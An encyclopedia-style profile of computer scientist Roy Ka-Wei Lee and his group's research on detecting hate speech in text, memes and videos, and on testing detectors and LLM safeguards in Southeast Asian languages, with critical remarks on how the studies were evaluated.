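# Roy Ka-Wei Lee, computational social scientist and head of SUTD's Social AI Studio

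## Roy Ka-Wei Lee's career from Singapore Management University to SUTD

Roy Ka-Wei Lee is a computer scientist and Associate Professor at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), where he leads the Social AI Studio, a research group that works on online harm. His field is computational social science, which uses large digital datasets and computer models to study human behaviour. Much of his work since 2020 concerns hate speech, meaning abuse of groups or individuals based on a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. He has also tested AI models in Southeast Asian languages and done safety work with the Singapore government.

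Hate speech detection matters to AI safety because developers who deploy large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to read and write language, often use a similar tool. They place a second, smaller model before or after the LLM to label prompts and answers as safe or harmful, and it can fail in the same ways as a hate speech detector. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a paper introducing such a safeguard for eight languages used in Southeast Asia, gives the example of a prompt that assumed all Indonesians are Muslim. Leading safeguards let it through, and the LLM gave a harmful answer.

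Many Southeast Asian languages are low-resource, meaning that little text or labelled data is available for training AI systems. The region has more than 671 million people, but according to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), safety researchers have paid its languages little attention, and test sets translated from English miss local nuance. Singlish, Singapore's everyday English-based vernacular, which borrows from Chinese languages, Malay and Tamil, is a further difficulty. The American tweets used to train a detector probably contain very little of it.

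### Degrees and appointments

Lee earned all three of his degrees at Singapore Management University (SMU) on full scholarships. SUTD's profile page, *Roy Lee*, lists a bachelor's degree in Information Systems Management (2013), a master's in Applied Information Systems (2014) and a PhD in Information Systems (2018). He was also a research fellow at SMU's Living Analytics Research Centre and an adjunct lecturer, teaching undergraduates data mining and business analytics.

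In 2019 he moved to Canada as an Assistant Professor of Computer Science at the University of Saskatchewan, whose *New faculty welcome* gives no month for his arrival. SUTD's profile gives no date for his return to Singapore, but he probably moved in the second half of 2020. *On Analyzing Antisocial Behaviors Amid COVID-19 Pandemic* (Awal, Cao and colleagues, 2020) still listed him at Saskatchewan in July of that year, while Cao and Lee's *HateGAN* (2020), published at a computational linguistics conference in the second week of December, listed him at SUTD.

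His promotion is just as hard to date. SUTD called him an Associate Professor on 1 April 2026 in *Keeping children away from harmful social media content is key focus* (2026), a notice about a television news item. Older pages, including IPIE's *Prof. Roy Ka-Wei Lee*, still list him as an Assistant Professor. He is also SUTD's Cheng Tsang Man Early Career Chair Professor and Associate Head of Pillar (Research) in Information Systems Technology and Design (a pillar is roughly a department). SUTD's undated staff list, *Leadership and faculty*, gives both posts alongside the title Assistant Professor, so he held them before the promotion.

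### The doctoral research

Lee's doctoral research examined how the same people behave across several social platforms. In the notice Singapore Management University posted for his thesis defence, he pointed out that most researchers had studied one platform at a time, which can give a lopsided picture of a person. His dissertation, *Analyzing and modeling users in multiple online social platforms* (2018), gives the example of someone who posts about politics on Twitter and about music on Tumblr. Anyone who reads only that person's tweets will miss their interest in music.

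Ee-Peng Lim, a professor of information systems at SMU, supervised Lee's dissertation and chaired its committee. David Lo, a committee member, co-wrote studies of software developers with Lee. Lee's other main early co-author was Tuan-Anh Hoang, a more senior researcher. Lee wrote in his acknowledgements that he learned the topic modelling behind the second half of the thesis from Hoang.

That half includes *On analyzing user topic-specific platform preferences across multiple social media sites*, in which Lee, Hoang and Lim (2017) studied whether people post about different topics on different platforms, such as food on Instagram and sport on Twitter. To match people's accounts across platforms, they started from 234,289 Twitter users who gave Singapore as their location and looked for those whose profiles also named an Instagram or Tumblr account. They also scanned Instagram and Tumblr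 profiles for links, then dropped dead accounts and inactive users. This left 2,785 people and about 5.8 million posts from 2015. About 85% of the posts were tweets, and only 22 people were active on all three platforms.

Topic models work on words, so they could not process the photos and videos directly. Captions were a poor substitute because about 23% of the Tumblr posts had none, and many captions did not describe the picture. Lee and colleagues instead ran the images and videos through Clarifai, a commercial image recognition service, and used the word tags it produced.

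Their model, MultiLDA, extends latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard statistical method for finding topics in a collection of texts. A topic here is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, so that a food topic gives high probability to words like "dinner". MultiLDA rests on a simplified account of how a user *u* comes to write a post:

1. The user picks one topic, *k*, from a personal mix of interests, θᵤ.
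2. For each word, the toss of a biased coin decides whether the word comes from topic *k* or from a background list of words common to all topics.
3. The user picks a platform, *p*, from a personal set of preferences for that topic, σᵤₖ.

Multiplying the steps gives the probability of a post:

θᵤ(*k*) × P(words | *k*) × σᵤₖ(*p*)

The last factor is new. TwitterLDA, the earlier model that Lee and colleagues compared with theirs, includes the first two but ignores platforms. Topics and preferences can't be observed directly, so the researchers inferred them from the posts using Gibbs sampling, which starts with random topic assignments and then redraws each one in turn, given all the others. They ran 600 rounds and discarded the first 100 to keep the random start from affecting the result.

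They then held back 10–20% of each person's posts and tested the two models on them. MultiLDA was barely better at modelling the words. Lee and colleagues took this as a sign that few users had strong topic-specific preferences, which is rather awkward for a model built around such preferences. It did much better at guessing which platform a post came from, with an average F1 score of 0.947 out of 1, about 30% above TwitterLDA. (F1 combines how many of the guesses for a platform are right with how many of that platform's posts the model finds.)

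I would not read too much into that gap, one might say, and the paper's own example suggests why.

One user in the study by Lee and colleagues, labeled User1659, made 95 posts on Twitter and 20 on Instagram. MultiLDA predicted the right platform for about 92% of this user's test posts. TwitterLDA did so for only 8%, because many of the tweets were about music and entertainment, and it assigned that topic to Tumblr, where it was most popular. But guessing Twitter every time would have been right for about 83% of this user's posts. Lee and colleagues did not test a rule that guesses each person's most-used platform, so their result could reflect either a preference for certain topics on certain platforms or just a habit of posting mostly on one platform.

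The data represented each Instagram post as a list of machine-made picture tags, while tweets were written by people, so some of the difference between platforms may come from vocabulary. The broad pattern is still believable. The leading topics were daily life and relationships on Twitter, gatherings, outings and fashion on Instagram, and music, entertainment and fashion on Tumblr. Lee and colleagues proposed that a later version of the model take the type of post into account.

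The researchers also measured how much each person's topics differed between platforms, but they may have read the scores backwards. They used a divergence, which by their own formula is zero when two sets of topics are identical, yet they interpreted zero as completely different. They therefore concluded that many people posted about very different things on Instagram and Tumblr. Under the usual interpretation, those people posted about similar things, which would fit better with the popular topics the two platforms shared. Unless the researchers inverted the scores before plotting them, this finding is unreliable.

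The first topic in the thesis was friendship. Lee and Lim had presented *Friendship Maintenance and Prediction in Multiple Social Networks* (2017) at a conference in 2016. Using matched Twitter and Instagram accounts, they found that most people keep different friends on different platforms, with only a small clique in common. They also tried to predict missing friendship links, which could help a platform suggest people a new user already knows elsewhere.

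Lee and Lo (2017) applied the same idea to programmers in *GitHub and Stack Overflow*, comparing what developers do on GitHub, where they share code, with what they do on Stack Overflow, where they ask and answer technical questions. On average, 39% of the code repositories and questions a developer took part in fell within interests common to both sites. Developers who contributed to the same repositories or answered the same questions shared more interests than those who met through other activities. In the last part of the thesis, Lee modelled which users are influential on a given topic across Instagram and Twitter.

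### The turn to hate speech

When Saskatchewan welcomed Lee in 2019, it listed his interests as social network analysis, user modelling, recommender systems, machine learning and data mining. Neither that list nor his dissertation covered abuse. In SUTD's selection of his publications, the first sign of a change is a paper from August 2019, *Topic enhanced word embedding for toxic content detection in Q&A sites* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2019), with Lee as last author. It aimed to detect insincere questions, ones built on a false premise, by adding information about topics to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a neural network. Lee had also used topics to make sense of short posts in his earlier work.

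Lee's research turned to hate speech itself in 2020 with DeepHate, a detector that combines word embeddings with sentiment and topics. The paper, *DeepHate* (Cao, Lee and Hoang, 2021), was posted online the year after its conference publication, so a copy from March 2021 still has Lee's Saskatchewan address. Hoang's co-authorship is another link to Lee's doctoral work. Also in 2020, Awal and colleagues collected more than 40 million tweets about COVID-19, labelled antisocial ones automatically, and found that new terms of abuse had appeared during the pandemic.

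He was still researching other topics in 2020. SUTD's list for that year also includes two papers on solving mathematical word problems, one on matching accounts that belong to the same person, and one on finding images from sketches.

The first paper with his SUTD address dealt with a basic difficulty in the field, the rarity of hateful posts in the data. In one widely used set of 24,783 tweets, annotators marked only 1,430 as hate, under 6%. Cao and Lee showed that a detector can score well on such data while missing most of the hateful posts. Their example was an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, which had an F1 score of 89.2 out of 100 over all the tweets but found only 27.4% of the hateful ones.

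Cao and Lee's remedy, HateGAN, generated more examples. One network generated artificial tweets, a second assessed whether they looked real, and a separate scorer rated how toxic they were and how far they attacked an identity. The first network received a higher reward for tweets that did well on both counts. Cao and Lee then added these tweets to the training data and reported that F1 on the hate class improved by an average of 5%.

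In their experiments on the set of 24,783 tweets, HateGAN raised the share of hateful tweets that the LSTM found from 27.4% to 28.6%. Upsampling, a simpler method that repeats examples of the rare class to give it more weight, raised it to 52.4%. But only 34.2% of the tweets flagged as hate with upsampling were flagged correctly, against 53.2% with HateGAN. Upsampling is therefore the better choice if missing a hateful post does more harm than a false alarm.

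By March 2021 Lee and his co-authors had also designed a detector to reflect a definition of hate speech. In *AngryBERT*, Awal, Cao and colleagues (2021) defined hate speech as offensive language that targets individuals or groups, and they trained their model on two matching side tasks, recognising emotion and identifying the target. Their definition is broader than the one at the start of this section because it does not require a protected group, so an insult aimed at one person, with no reference to religion or ethnicity, could count.

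## The Social AI Studio, its people and its detectors for hateful posts, memes and videos

Lee's Social AI Studio aims to design "next-generation social artificial intelligence systems", according to *Roy Ka-Wei Lee*, a profile on the site of the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE). That aim is vague, but *The Future of AI in Online Safety* (Lee, 2024), slides for a talk to TikTok, lists four more concrete themes: profiling users across several social media platforms, online safety and cyber abuse, generating social language, and recommender systems. The first continues his doctoral research. The second shares its name with the Online Safety & Cyber Abuse Research (OSCAR) network, which Lee also heads.

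The Studio probably began between late 2020, when Lee joined SUTD, and 19 May 2022, when he mentioned it in an article on SUTD's website, *Combating Toxic Memes with Artificial Intelligence* (2022). His slides credit the Studio with DeepHate, which he co-wrote at Saskatchewan, so he seems to use the name for some work that predates it.

### Students and collaborators

Much of the early work came from people outside SUTD. Rui Cao co-wrote DeepHate at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (UESTC), then HateGAN, AngryBERT and the meme detector DisMultiHate as a doctoral student at SMU. Md Rabiul Awal, the first author of AngryBERT, was at the University of Saskatchewan. Lee is listed first on the DisMultiHate paper, but according to a footnote there, the author order is incorrect and the chief contributors were Cao and Ziqing Fan of UESTC.

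The video research is more clearly SUTD's own. Han Wang is the first author of all four video papers discussed below, and Rui Yang Tan co-wrote the first two. Ming Shan Hee worked on memes, including HatReD, a dataset of hateful memes with written explanations of why each one is hateful. Hee and Lee also wrote SGHateCheck (2024), a test of hate speech detectors in Singapore's languages, with Ri Chi Ng, Nirmalendu Prakash and Kenny Choo. SEAHateCheck (2026) applies the same kind of test to other Southeast Asian languages.

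As an SUTD undergraduate, Chia-Yu Hung did research under Lee and another professor, Soujanya Poria. Hung graduated in 2024 and began a PhD with Poria at Nanyang Technological University.

### Detectors for text

DeepHate uses LDA, the method behind Lee's doctoral model, to find a post's topics. It also uses sentiment. The hate speech datasets had no sentiment labels, so Cao and colleagues used an existing tool, VADER, to label each tweet as positive, negative or neutral.

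AngryBERT uses one copy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, for its main task and two side tasks, recognising emotions and targets. Because the tasks share this model, the extra datasets partly make up for the shortage of hateful examples. The gains were small. On the set of 24,783 tweets that Cao and Lee had used to test HateGAN, Awal and colleagues reported an F1 score of 90.71 out of 100, against 90.34 for BERT alone. On two other datasets, AngryBERT beat BERT alone by about 1.3 points. On the largest of the three datasets, DeepHate scored 79.09, below the 80.22 of a plain LSTM.

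These scores, like the LSTM's score in the HateGAN paper, do not show how many hateful tweets the detectors missed, because they are averages over all the tweets.

HEAR predicts how much hate a post will provoke, whether or not the post itself is hateful. This could help moderators decide which threads to watch. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2021) report in *Early prediction of hate speech propagation* that HEAR, given 15 minutes of data on a post's spread, beat the best existing methods by more than 10% on F1.

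### How DisMultiHate classifies a meme

A hateful meme is an image with text whose hateful meaning often appears only when the two are read together. Lee's 2022 article illustrates this with a milder example, a picture of a skunk with the words "Love the way you smell today". The words alone are a compliment, but the skunk makes them an insult. A program needs background information that skunks stink to detect it.

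Lee, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling Hate in Online Memes*, tried to improve detection by having the program work out whom a meme is about. Suppose someone posts a harmless meme of three women crossing a finish line, with the caption "Catch us if you can". DisMultiHate would process it in four steps:

1. **Gathering words.** Software reads the caption and erases it from the picture. A Google service suggests what the picture shows, perhaps "marathon", and a face classifier called FairFace guesses each person's race and gender. The program adds these words to the caption.
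2. **Turning words and picture into numbers.** BERT converts the words into a list of numbers, *s*. Another network picks out regions of the picture, such as the runners and the tape. The program gives more weight to regions that fit the words and combines them into a second list, *v*.
3. **Separating the target.** The program projects *s* and *v* into a shared space, where each position should stand for one kind of target, such as gender or religion. For the words, it selects a single position, ideally gender in this case. During training, a penalty pushes the picture's list towards the same choice.
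4. **Deciding.** The program joins *s* and *v* and calculates a score between 0 and 1. It labels the meme hateful if the score is above 0.5.

The formula for the score is:

*y* = σ(*w* · [*s*, *v*] + *b*)

Here *w* and *b* are numbers the program learns, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The target chosen in step 3 does not appear in the formula. It affects the decision only indirectly, because training adjusts *s* and *v* to reduce two errors at once:

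total error = prediction error + μ × matching error

The matching error measures how far the picture and the words disagree about the target. Its weight, μ, was only 0.05 for Facebook's memes.

The program had to learn to identify targets without labels. To check whether it did, Lee and colleagues entered queries such as "Muslim woman" and looked at the memes whose pictures matched best. The examples they show are mostly convincing, but they are few, and the researchers did not calculate a score. The face classifier had also supplied words for gender and race, so the examples are weak evidence that the program learned to find targets on its own.

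### What the accuracy figures mean

The main test used memes from Facebook's Hateful Memes Challenge, a 2020 contest with a dataset of 10,000 memes. Half of the test memes were hateful, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Lee and colleagues also removed parts of DisMultiHate to see how much each contributed.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT, using the caption only | 58.3% |
| VL-BERT, a rival that uses text and images | 71.4% |
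| DisMultiHate without Google's image descriptions | 60.6% |
| DisMultiHate without the face classifier | 72.8% |
| DisMultiHate without target separation | 73.6% |
| Full DisMultiHate | 75.8% |

Separating the target, the paper's main idea, added 2.2 points, or 11 of the 500 test memes, which could easily be luck. Removing Google's descriptions lowered the score by 15.2 points. Most of DisMultiHate's world knowledge seems to have come from Google's service, although VL-BERT used the same descriptions and still did worse. On a second dataset, of memes about the 2016 US presidential election, separating the target helped more, raising F1 from 60.8 to 64.6.

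The model flagged a harmless meme about popping a blackhead as hateful, and Lee and colleagues suggested that the word "black" caused the error. They also found memes that Facebook's annotators seemed to have labelled wrongly, so some of the model's apparent errors may have been correct classifications.

In his 2022 article, Lee called DisMultiHate the best-performing algorithm, with about 75% accuracy, compared with 84% for humans and 73% for the winner of Facebook's contest. But these figures come from three different sets of memes. Lee and his colleagues tested DisMultiHate on the 500 memes Facebook had set aside for development, because Facebook had not released the answers for its test set. The human figure, 84.7% in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), is for the original test set. The organisers ranked the contest entries on another, "unseen" set. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using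 Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020), a report on a prize-winning entry, says the original test set had 1,000 memes and the unseen set 2,000.

So the figures don't show that DisMultiHate would have won the contest. The comparison with VL-BERT is fairer, because Lee and colleagues rebuilt that model from a top contestant's code and tested it on the same 500 memes. The gap between DisMultiHate and humans, about nine points, is probably large enough to be real, but its exact size is uncertain.

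Lee gave two reasons for that gap. First, detectors may lack the cultural context to interpret Singlish or a reference to a local event. Second, memes change quickly, so a detector trained on old ones works less well on new ones, such as the anti-vaccine memes that appeared during the pandemic. The Studio was considering training its detectors on Southeast Asian news and on Wikipedia articles in the region's languages. That might help with the first problem, but it would help with the second only if someone kept updating the training data.

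Much larger models have since replaced the ones inside DisMultiHate. Many newer detectors use vision-language models (VLMs), which take in images as well as text and can draw on far more general knowledge. In *Detecting Offensive Memes with Social Biases in Singapore Context* (2025), Cao, Shan and colleagues, who are unconnected with the Studio, fine-tuned VLMs on about 112,000 memes, about 31,000 of them from Singaporean sources. Their system reached 80.62% accuracy on a held-out test set.

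That number isn't comparable with DisMultiHate's 75.8%, because the memes and the definition of a harmful meme were different. The team addressed Lee's first reason directly, and they pointed out that DisMultiHate's results on Western, English-language memes are little evidence of how well it would work in Singapore. But GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, supplied most of their labels, and they spot-checked only 0.1% of the memes that had no human label, so their detector may have learned GPT-4V's mistakes about local humour.

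### MultiHateClip and the problem of rare hate

Videos add speech, tone and gesture to the words and images of a meme, and they take much longer to label. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *MultiHateClip*, built a dataset of 2,000 short videos, half in English from YouTube and half in Chinese from the video platform Bilibili. They searched with lists of hateful terms and focused on gender-based hate. According to Asia Research News' *Using MultiHateClip to enhance hateful video detection on YouTube and Bilibili*, the team reviewed more than 10,000 videos to find the 2,000.

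Human annotators labelled each video as hateful, offensive or normal. A hateful video discriminates against a group because of a characteristic such as sexual orientation, while an offensive one is distressing but does not attack a group in this way. For hateful and offensive videos, the annotators also marked which part was hateful or offensive, who the victims were, and whether the harm came from the words, the pictures or the sound. Most of these videos used some combination of the three, and women were the usual target.

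Hateful videos were rare even after this search. The English half has 82 hateful, 256 offensive and 662 normal videos, according to *Multimodal Hate Detection Using Dual-Stream Graph Neural Networks* (2025). Lee's slides give the same numbers for Bilibili, except with 622 normal videos, which makes the total 960 instead of 1,000. He probably swapped the two platforms and mistyped 662. If so, the Chinese half has 128 hateful, 194 offensive and 678 normal videos.

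Wang and colleagues tested several models on the dataset, including GPT-4V and Qwen-VL, a Chinese vision-language model. The models had trouble telling hateful videos from offensive ones, handled non-Western material poorly, and missed hate that was only implied. Lee said that humans also find it hard to tell hateful from offensive, so some of the models' errors may reflect doubtful labels.

Later researchers have mostly avoided that difficulty by merging the two classes. The graph neural network study did this, as did two other papers on video detectors, *Training-Free and Interpretable Hateful Video Detection via Multi-stage Adversarial Reasoning* (2026) and *CLARA* (2026). A practical reason is that a typical test set, a fifth of the data, would contain only about 16 hateful English videos. But a high score on the merged classes does not show that a model can recognise hate speech, because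 most of the videos in them are offensive but not hateful.

The dataset is also shrinking. Only 959 of the 1,000 Chinese videos were still available for the January 2026 paper on adversarial reasoning because Bilibili had removed the others. By August, *CLARA* listed 906 Chinese and 903 English videos. Scores from different years therefore come from slightly different tests, and the videos that platforms delete may well be among the worst.

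### Training on memes and judging live video

In *Cross-Modal Transfer from Memes to Videos*, Wang, Tan and Lee (2025) tried training video detectors on memes because so few videos were available. This worked poorly at first because the meme and video datasets defined hate differently, so they relabelled the memes. They gave Llama 3.2, a vision-language model from Meta, some labelled videos as examples and had it classify each meme by the same standard. When its label differed from the original, a human decided between them.

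After relabelling, training on memes worked about as well as training on videos, and sometimes better. The researchers measured this with macro-F1, the equally weighted average of each class's F1 score. Training on videos improved Llama's macro-F1 on MultiHateClip by up to 4%, and adding memes improved it by a further 3%. On HateMM, a set of 1,083 videos from the platform BitChute, the gains were 3% and 1%.

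Memes may have been such a good substitute for videos partly because Llama 3.2 could take only one image at a time. Its input for each video was the title, the transcript and a single random frame, with no sound, which is similar to a meme. A detector that used movement and tone of voice might gain less from training on memes.

In *HateClipSeg*, Wang, Wang and Lee (2025) moved from labelling whole videos to labelling segments. They divided 435 videos from YouTube and BitChute into 11,714 segments and labelled each as normal or as hateful, insulting, sexual, violent or about self-harm. The annotators agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.817, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The dataset has three tests: classifying a segment, finding the offensive parts of a longer video, and classifying a video as it plays.

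The last of these is the hardest to do cheaply, because a large model is slow and expensive to run every second. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *StreamSense*, combined a small, fast model with a fine-tuned Llama 3.2. Every second, the small model looks at the last 32 seconds of video, sound and text and makes a guess. The system accepts that guess unless the label has just changed or the small model's confidence is below a threshold:

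threshold = 0.5 + 0.5 × *d*/19

Here *d* is the number of seconds since Llama last made a successful prediction. After 10 seconds the small model's confidence has to be about 76%, and after 19 seconds the system calls Llama regardless of the small model's confidence. If Llama's confidence is also too low, the system can wait for more evidence. The confidence required of Llama falls during the wait, so the system has to decide eventually.

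One example in the paper is a film review. The reviewer says a film is reminiscent of *District 9* and starts a sentence about someone having watched it. The comment could still be praise at that point, so StreamSense waits. A few words later, the reviewer is clearly accusing the film of copying, and the system labels the comment negative.

On HateClipSeg, StreamSense had a macro-F1 of 72.06, against 68.51 for Llama alone and 63.94 for the small model alone. It called Llama for only about 27% of the decisions and averaged 0.3 seconds per prediction, against 0.8 for Llama alone. The time saving is probably the more solid result. When Wang and colleagues did not allow the system to wait, its score fell to 68.67, almost the same as Llama's. Nearly all of the improvement in accuracy came from waiting, which the system did at about 17% of the timestamps. The paper does not make clear how those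 timestamps were scored. If they were left out, StreamSense had an easier test than Llama.

The test also merged all five kinds of offensive content, so the score of 72.06 covers more than hate speech. Wang and colleagues recommend a short delay before the system decides, because it can use only what has already happened in the stream. A few seconds' delay would probably be worth it to a platform if it meant fewer false alarms.

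### Work outside online harm

StreamSense can also track a speaker's mood, and did so slightly better than Llama alone on two sets of YouTube videos. An earlier paper by Lee, with Zhiqiang Hu as first author, introduced DeepStyle, a method for working out who wrote a short text from its style. Lee has also worked on the inner workings of LLMs and on mathematical reasoning, including Math-LLaVA, a model that answers mathematics questions about images.

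## Tests of hate speech detection and chatbot safety in Southeast Asian languages

The scores for Lee's detectors come from held-out data, the part of a dataset that researchers keep back from training. These scores measure how well a detector has learned the dataset, but the held-out part has the same gaps as the training part. If nearly every post in the dataset that mentions Muslims is hateful, a detector can treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of hate and still score well.

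The exact formula for F1, the usual score, uses precision, the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, and recall, the share of hateful posts that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a dataset has 120 hateful posts, and a detector flags 100 posts, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 50%, and its F1 score is about 55 out of 100. The F1 score does not show which kinds of post the detector gets wrong. If 10 posts in a test set of 1,000 quote an insult to condemn it, a detector can misjudge all 10 and its score will drop only slightly.

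### How a functional test works

A functional test is a set of short, controlled examples that checks one ability, such as handling negation. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied this idea from software engineering to English hate speech detection. They chose 29 abilities to test after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people who work for organisations that deal with online hate.

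Most of the examples start as templates with a blank for the name of a group. Here is an invented one, much milder than the real cases:

| Version | Sentence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Template | [GROUP] are annoying. | None yet |
| Group name filled in | Old people are annoying. | Hateful |
| Negated | Old people are not annoying. | Not hateful |
| Counter-speech | It's unkind to say "old people are annoying". | Not hateful |

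The three finished sentences all contain "old people" and "annoying". A detector that only looks for those words will give all three the same label, so it must get at least one wrong. Filling the blank with other groups also shows whether the detector protects some groups better than others.

Röttger and colleagues trained one BERT model on the 24,783 tweets that Cao and Lee had used for HateGAN, and another on a larger set. Both had an F1 score of about 70 on held-out tweets. On HateCheck's 3,728 cases, they correctly classified only 12% of the negated sentences and about 30% of the counter-speech, and flagged the rest as hateful. Perspective, a commercial Google moderation tool, detected 89.5% of the hateful cases but correctly classified only 3.8% of the negated ones. A platform that relied on these tools would often delete posts that defend minorities.

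Good results are harder to interpret. Röttger and colleagues point out that passing a functional test shows only that a detector lacks one particular weakness, so these tests supplement held-out data rather than replace it.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages, including Mandarin, with up to 27 tests in each. Lee's group then applied it to languages spoken in Southeast Asia.

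### Singlish, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil

*SGHateCheck* (Ng, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) contains tests for four languages spoken in Singapore. Its Mandarin templates come from *Multilingual HateCheck*. For the other three languages, ChatGPT and Google Translate produced drafts, and at least two bilingual translators per language corrected or rewrote them. The translators could depart from the English. For example, Malay has no direct equivalent of one common English swear word, so they found another expression or dropped the template. The Singlish and Mandarin sets also test disguised spellings, such as numbers in place of letters.

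The researchers chose the groups to fill the blanks with help from Singapore's laws on religious harmony and hate speech, and from local experts.

The dataset's reported size varies. The templates produced 21,152 cases, but native speakers checked only 10,926 of them. The researchers then removed 532 on which the annotators disagreed with each other or with the intended label, leaving 10,394 for the experiments. SUTD's press release, *AI-powered tool to detect hate speech in Southeast Asian languages* (2024), rounds the number of annotated cases up to "over 11,000". It also describes SGHateCheck as a tool that can tell hateful comments from harmless ones, which is misleading because SGHateCheck is a test for such tools.

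Ng and colleagues tried it on five models: mBERT, which is a multilingual version of BERT, and four LLMs with about 7 billion parameters each. They fine-tuned each model twice, once on English posts alone and once on English, Mandarin and Malay posts. Most of the models were right about roughly 80% of held-out posts. Their results on the functional tests were far worse:

| Language | Hateful cases found after English training | Hateful cases found after multilingual training |
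|---|---|---|
| Singlish | 27.7% | 45.5% |
| Malay | 8.7% | 50.2% |
| Mandarin | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| Tamil | 0.8% | 5.8% |

These are averages over the five models. After English training, the models labelled almost everything as harmless, the opposite of the fault Röttger and colleagues found in BERT. Multilingual training helped a lot in Malay and Mandarin but also made the models flag more harmless sentences. Neither training set contained any Tamil, which probably explains most of the failure in that language.

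The two best models, Mistral and SeaLLM, had the same trouble with counter-speech as the English detectors. They correctly classified at most 21.9% of sentences that quoted hate to denounce it. So a model that catches more hate may do so partly by reacting to hateful words, regardless of who uses them or why.

### Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese

In the 2024 press release, Lee said he wanted to add languages such as Thai and Vietnamese. *SEAHateCheck*, from March 2026, adds both, along with Indonesian and Tagalog. It has 655 templates and 22 functional tests for each language.

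LLMs again drafted the translations. For Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, translators and local experts first agreed on one template for each test. The LLMs used these as examples when translating 100 more, which the translators corrected. The corrected versions then served as examples for the rest. Local experts also consulted each country's laws to decide which groups to include, so the Philippine and Vietnamese sets cover people living with HIV, and the Thai set covers vulnerable workers.

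Twelve native speakers, three per language, checked 16,415 of the resulting cases. The researchers kept a case only if all three annotators agreed on the label, the label matched the template, and nobody found the sentence unnatural or unclear without context. This left 13,579 validated cases.

Templates can sound stiff, so the researchers also had an LLM write 19,802 cases in more colloquial language, using the validated ones as examples. They chose a version of SEA-LION, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, because it refused less often than the alternative. These cases are less reliable. Annotators checked only 400 and judged 72% of those to be high quality. The Indonesian cases averaged only 0.47 out of 1 for testing the intended ability, so they are a poor guide to why a detector fails.

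The researchers tested 12 LLMs on the validated cases and then fine-tuned the nine smaller, open ones on up to 5,000 social media posts per language. Here are the F1 scores of four models:

| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, from OpenAI | 89.01 | 82.59 | 80.21 | 87.63 |
| Gemma, from Google | 80.36 | 77.25 | 76.55 | 83.09 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 81.72 | 80.26 | 82.32 | 88.68 |
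| Ministral, from Mistral | 66.53 | 65.97 | 68.82 | 75.15 |
| Ministral, fine-tuned | 56.49 | 65.61 | 66.87 | 80.05 |
| Pangea, a multilingual model | 68.29 | 53.76 | 57.08 | 73.94 |
| Pangea, fine-tuned | 65.22 | 67.76 | 65.98 | 83.03 |

Before fine-tuning, 10 of the 12 models did better in Vietnamese than in any of the other three languages. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which lists Vietnamese as a weak language and suggests that its tones are the cause. Tagalog was the hardest for eight models, including Pangea, which was not originally trained on it. But the four strongest models all did worst in Thai, so Tagalog's difficulty may come mainly from a lack of training data, which larger models can partly overcome.

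The team also ran the newer models on SGHateCheck, and o3 scored 85.96 in Tamil, the language in which the 2024 models had detected almost no hate speech.

Fine-tuning improved all nine models in Vietnamese and eight in Tagalog, but made six worse in Indonesian. The researchers suggest that the Indonesian training posts were too unbalanced, since only 1,457 of the 5,000 were hateful. Imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because seven models also got worse in Mandarin, where exactly half of the training posts were hateful. For Mandarin, the researchers point instead to the disguised spellings in the tests, which the training posts may not have contained. Gemma lost 12 points in Mandarin but gained almost 12 in Singlish, even though the posts used to train it for Singlish came from general English-language datasets.

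The results for individual abilities are similar to those from HateCheck. Most models recognised threats, slurs and hateful swearing. They did worst on counter-speech and also had trouble with negated hate. Fine-tuning improved the counter-speech scores in several languages, but many were still below the 50% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning also made the models worse at recognising implied hate in some languages. The training posts probably contained plenty of open abuse and few examples of people arguing against it.

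Models were also better at detecting hate based on religion or ethnicity than hate against disabled people or people living with HIV. A detector with a good overall score could still be poor at detecting hate against some groups.

### What the templates leave out

The researchers acknowledge several limits. Their templates have at most two sentences, while real abuse may build up over a conversation. National laws can be slow to recognise a vulnerable group, so using them to choose groups may leave some out. The researchers also designed no cases that mix languages, although people in the region do this constantly, sometimes to evade moderation.

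Lee had already worked on mixed-language data with Paul Röttger, the first author of HateCheck. They both co-authored *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data* (Haber, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), which published 15,000 labelled Reddit comments. The researchers started with the most active users of Reddit's Singapore forum and followed them to other forums. Their software struggled to recognise mixed-language comments, so they kept those it identified as Indonesian or Malay. Although the collection started with a Singapore forum, about 81% of the final comments were in Indonesian and only 1.5%, or 218, were in Singlish.

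It also covers more than hate speech, because it defines an "online attack" as any aggression towards an identifiable target. Most of the attacks were on individuals.

The dataset's real posts were still much harder to label consistently than templates. All three annotators agreed on whether a comment was an attack only 49.4% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1, was 0.314, against 0.85 for SEAHateCheck's template cases. When Haber and colleagues translated everything into English and used an English detector, it found 49.6% of the attacks. The best model, trained on Indonesian tweets, found 68.2%.

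Röttger and Roy Lee worked together again on veiled abuse. *Improving covert toxicity detection by retrieving and generating references* (Dong-Ho Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2024) found that detectors did better when an LLM first suggested what a post might mean.

### Whether chatbots produce hate themselves

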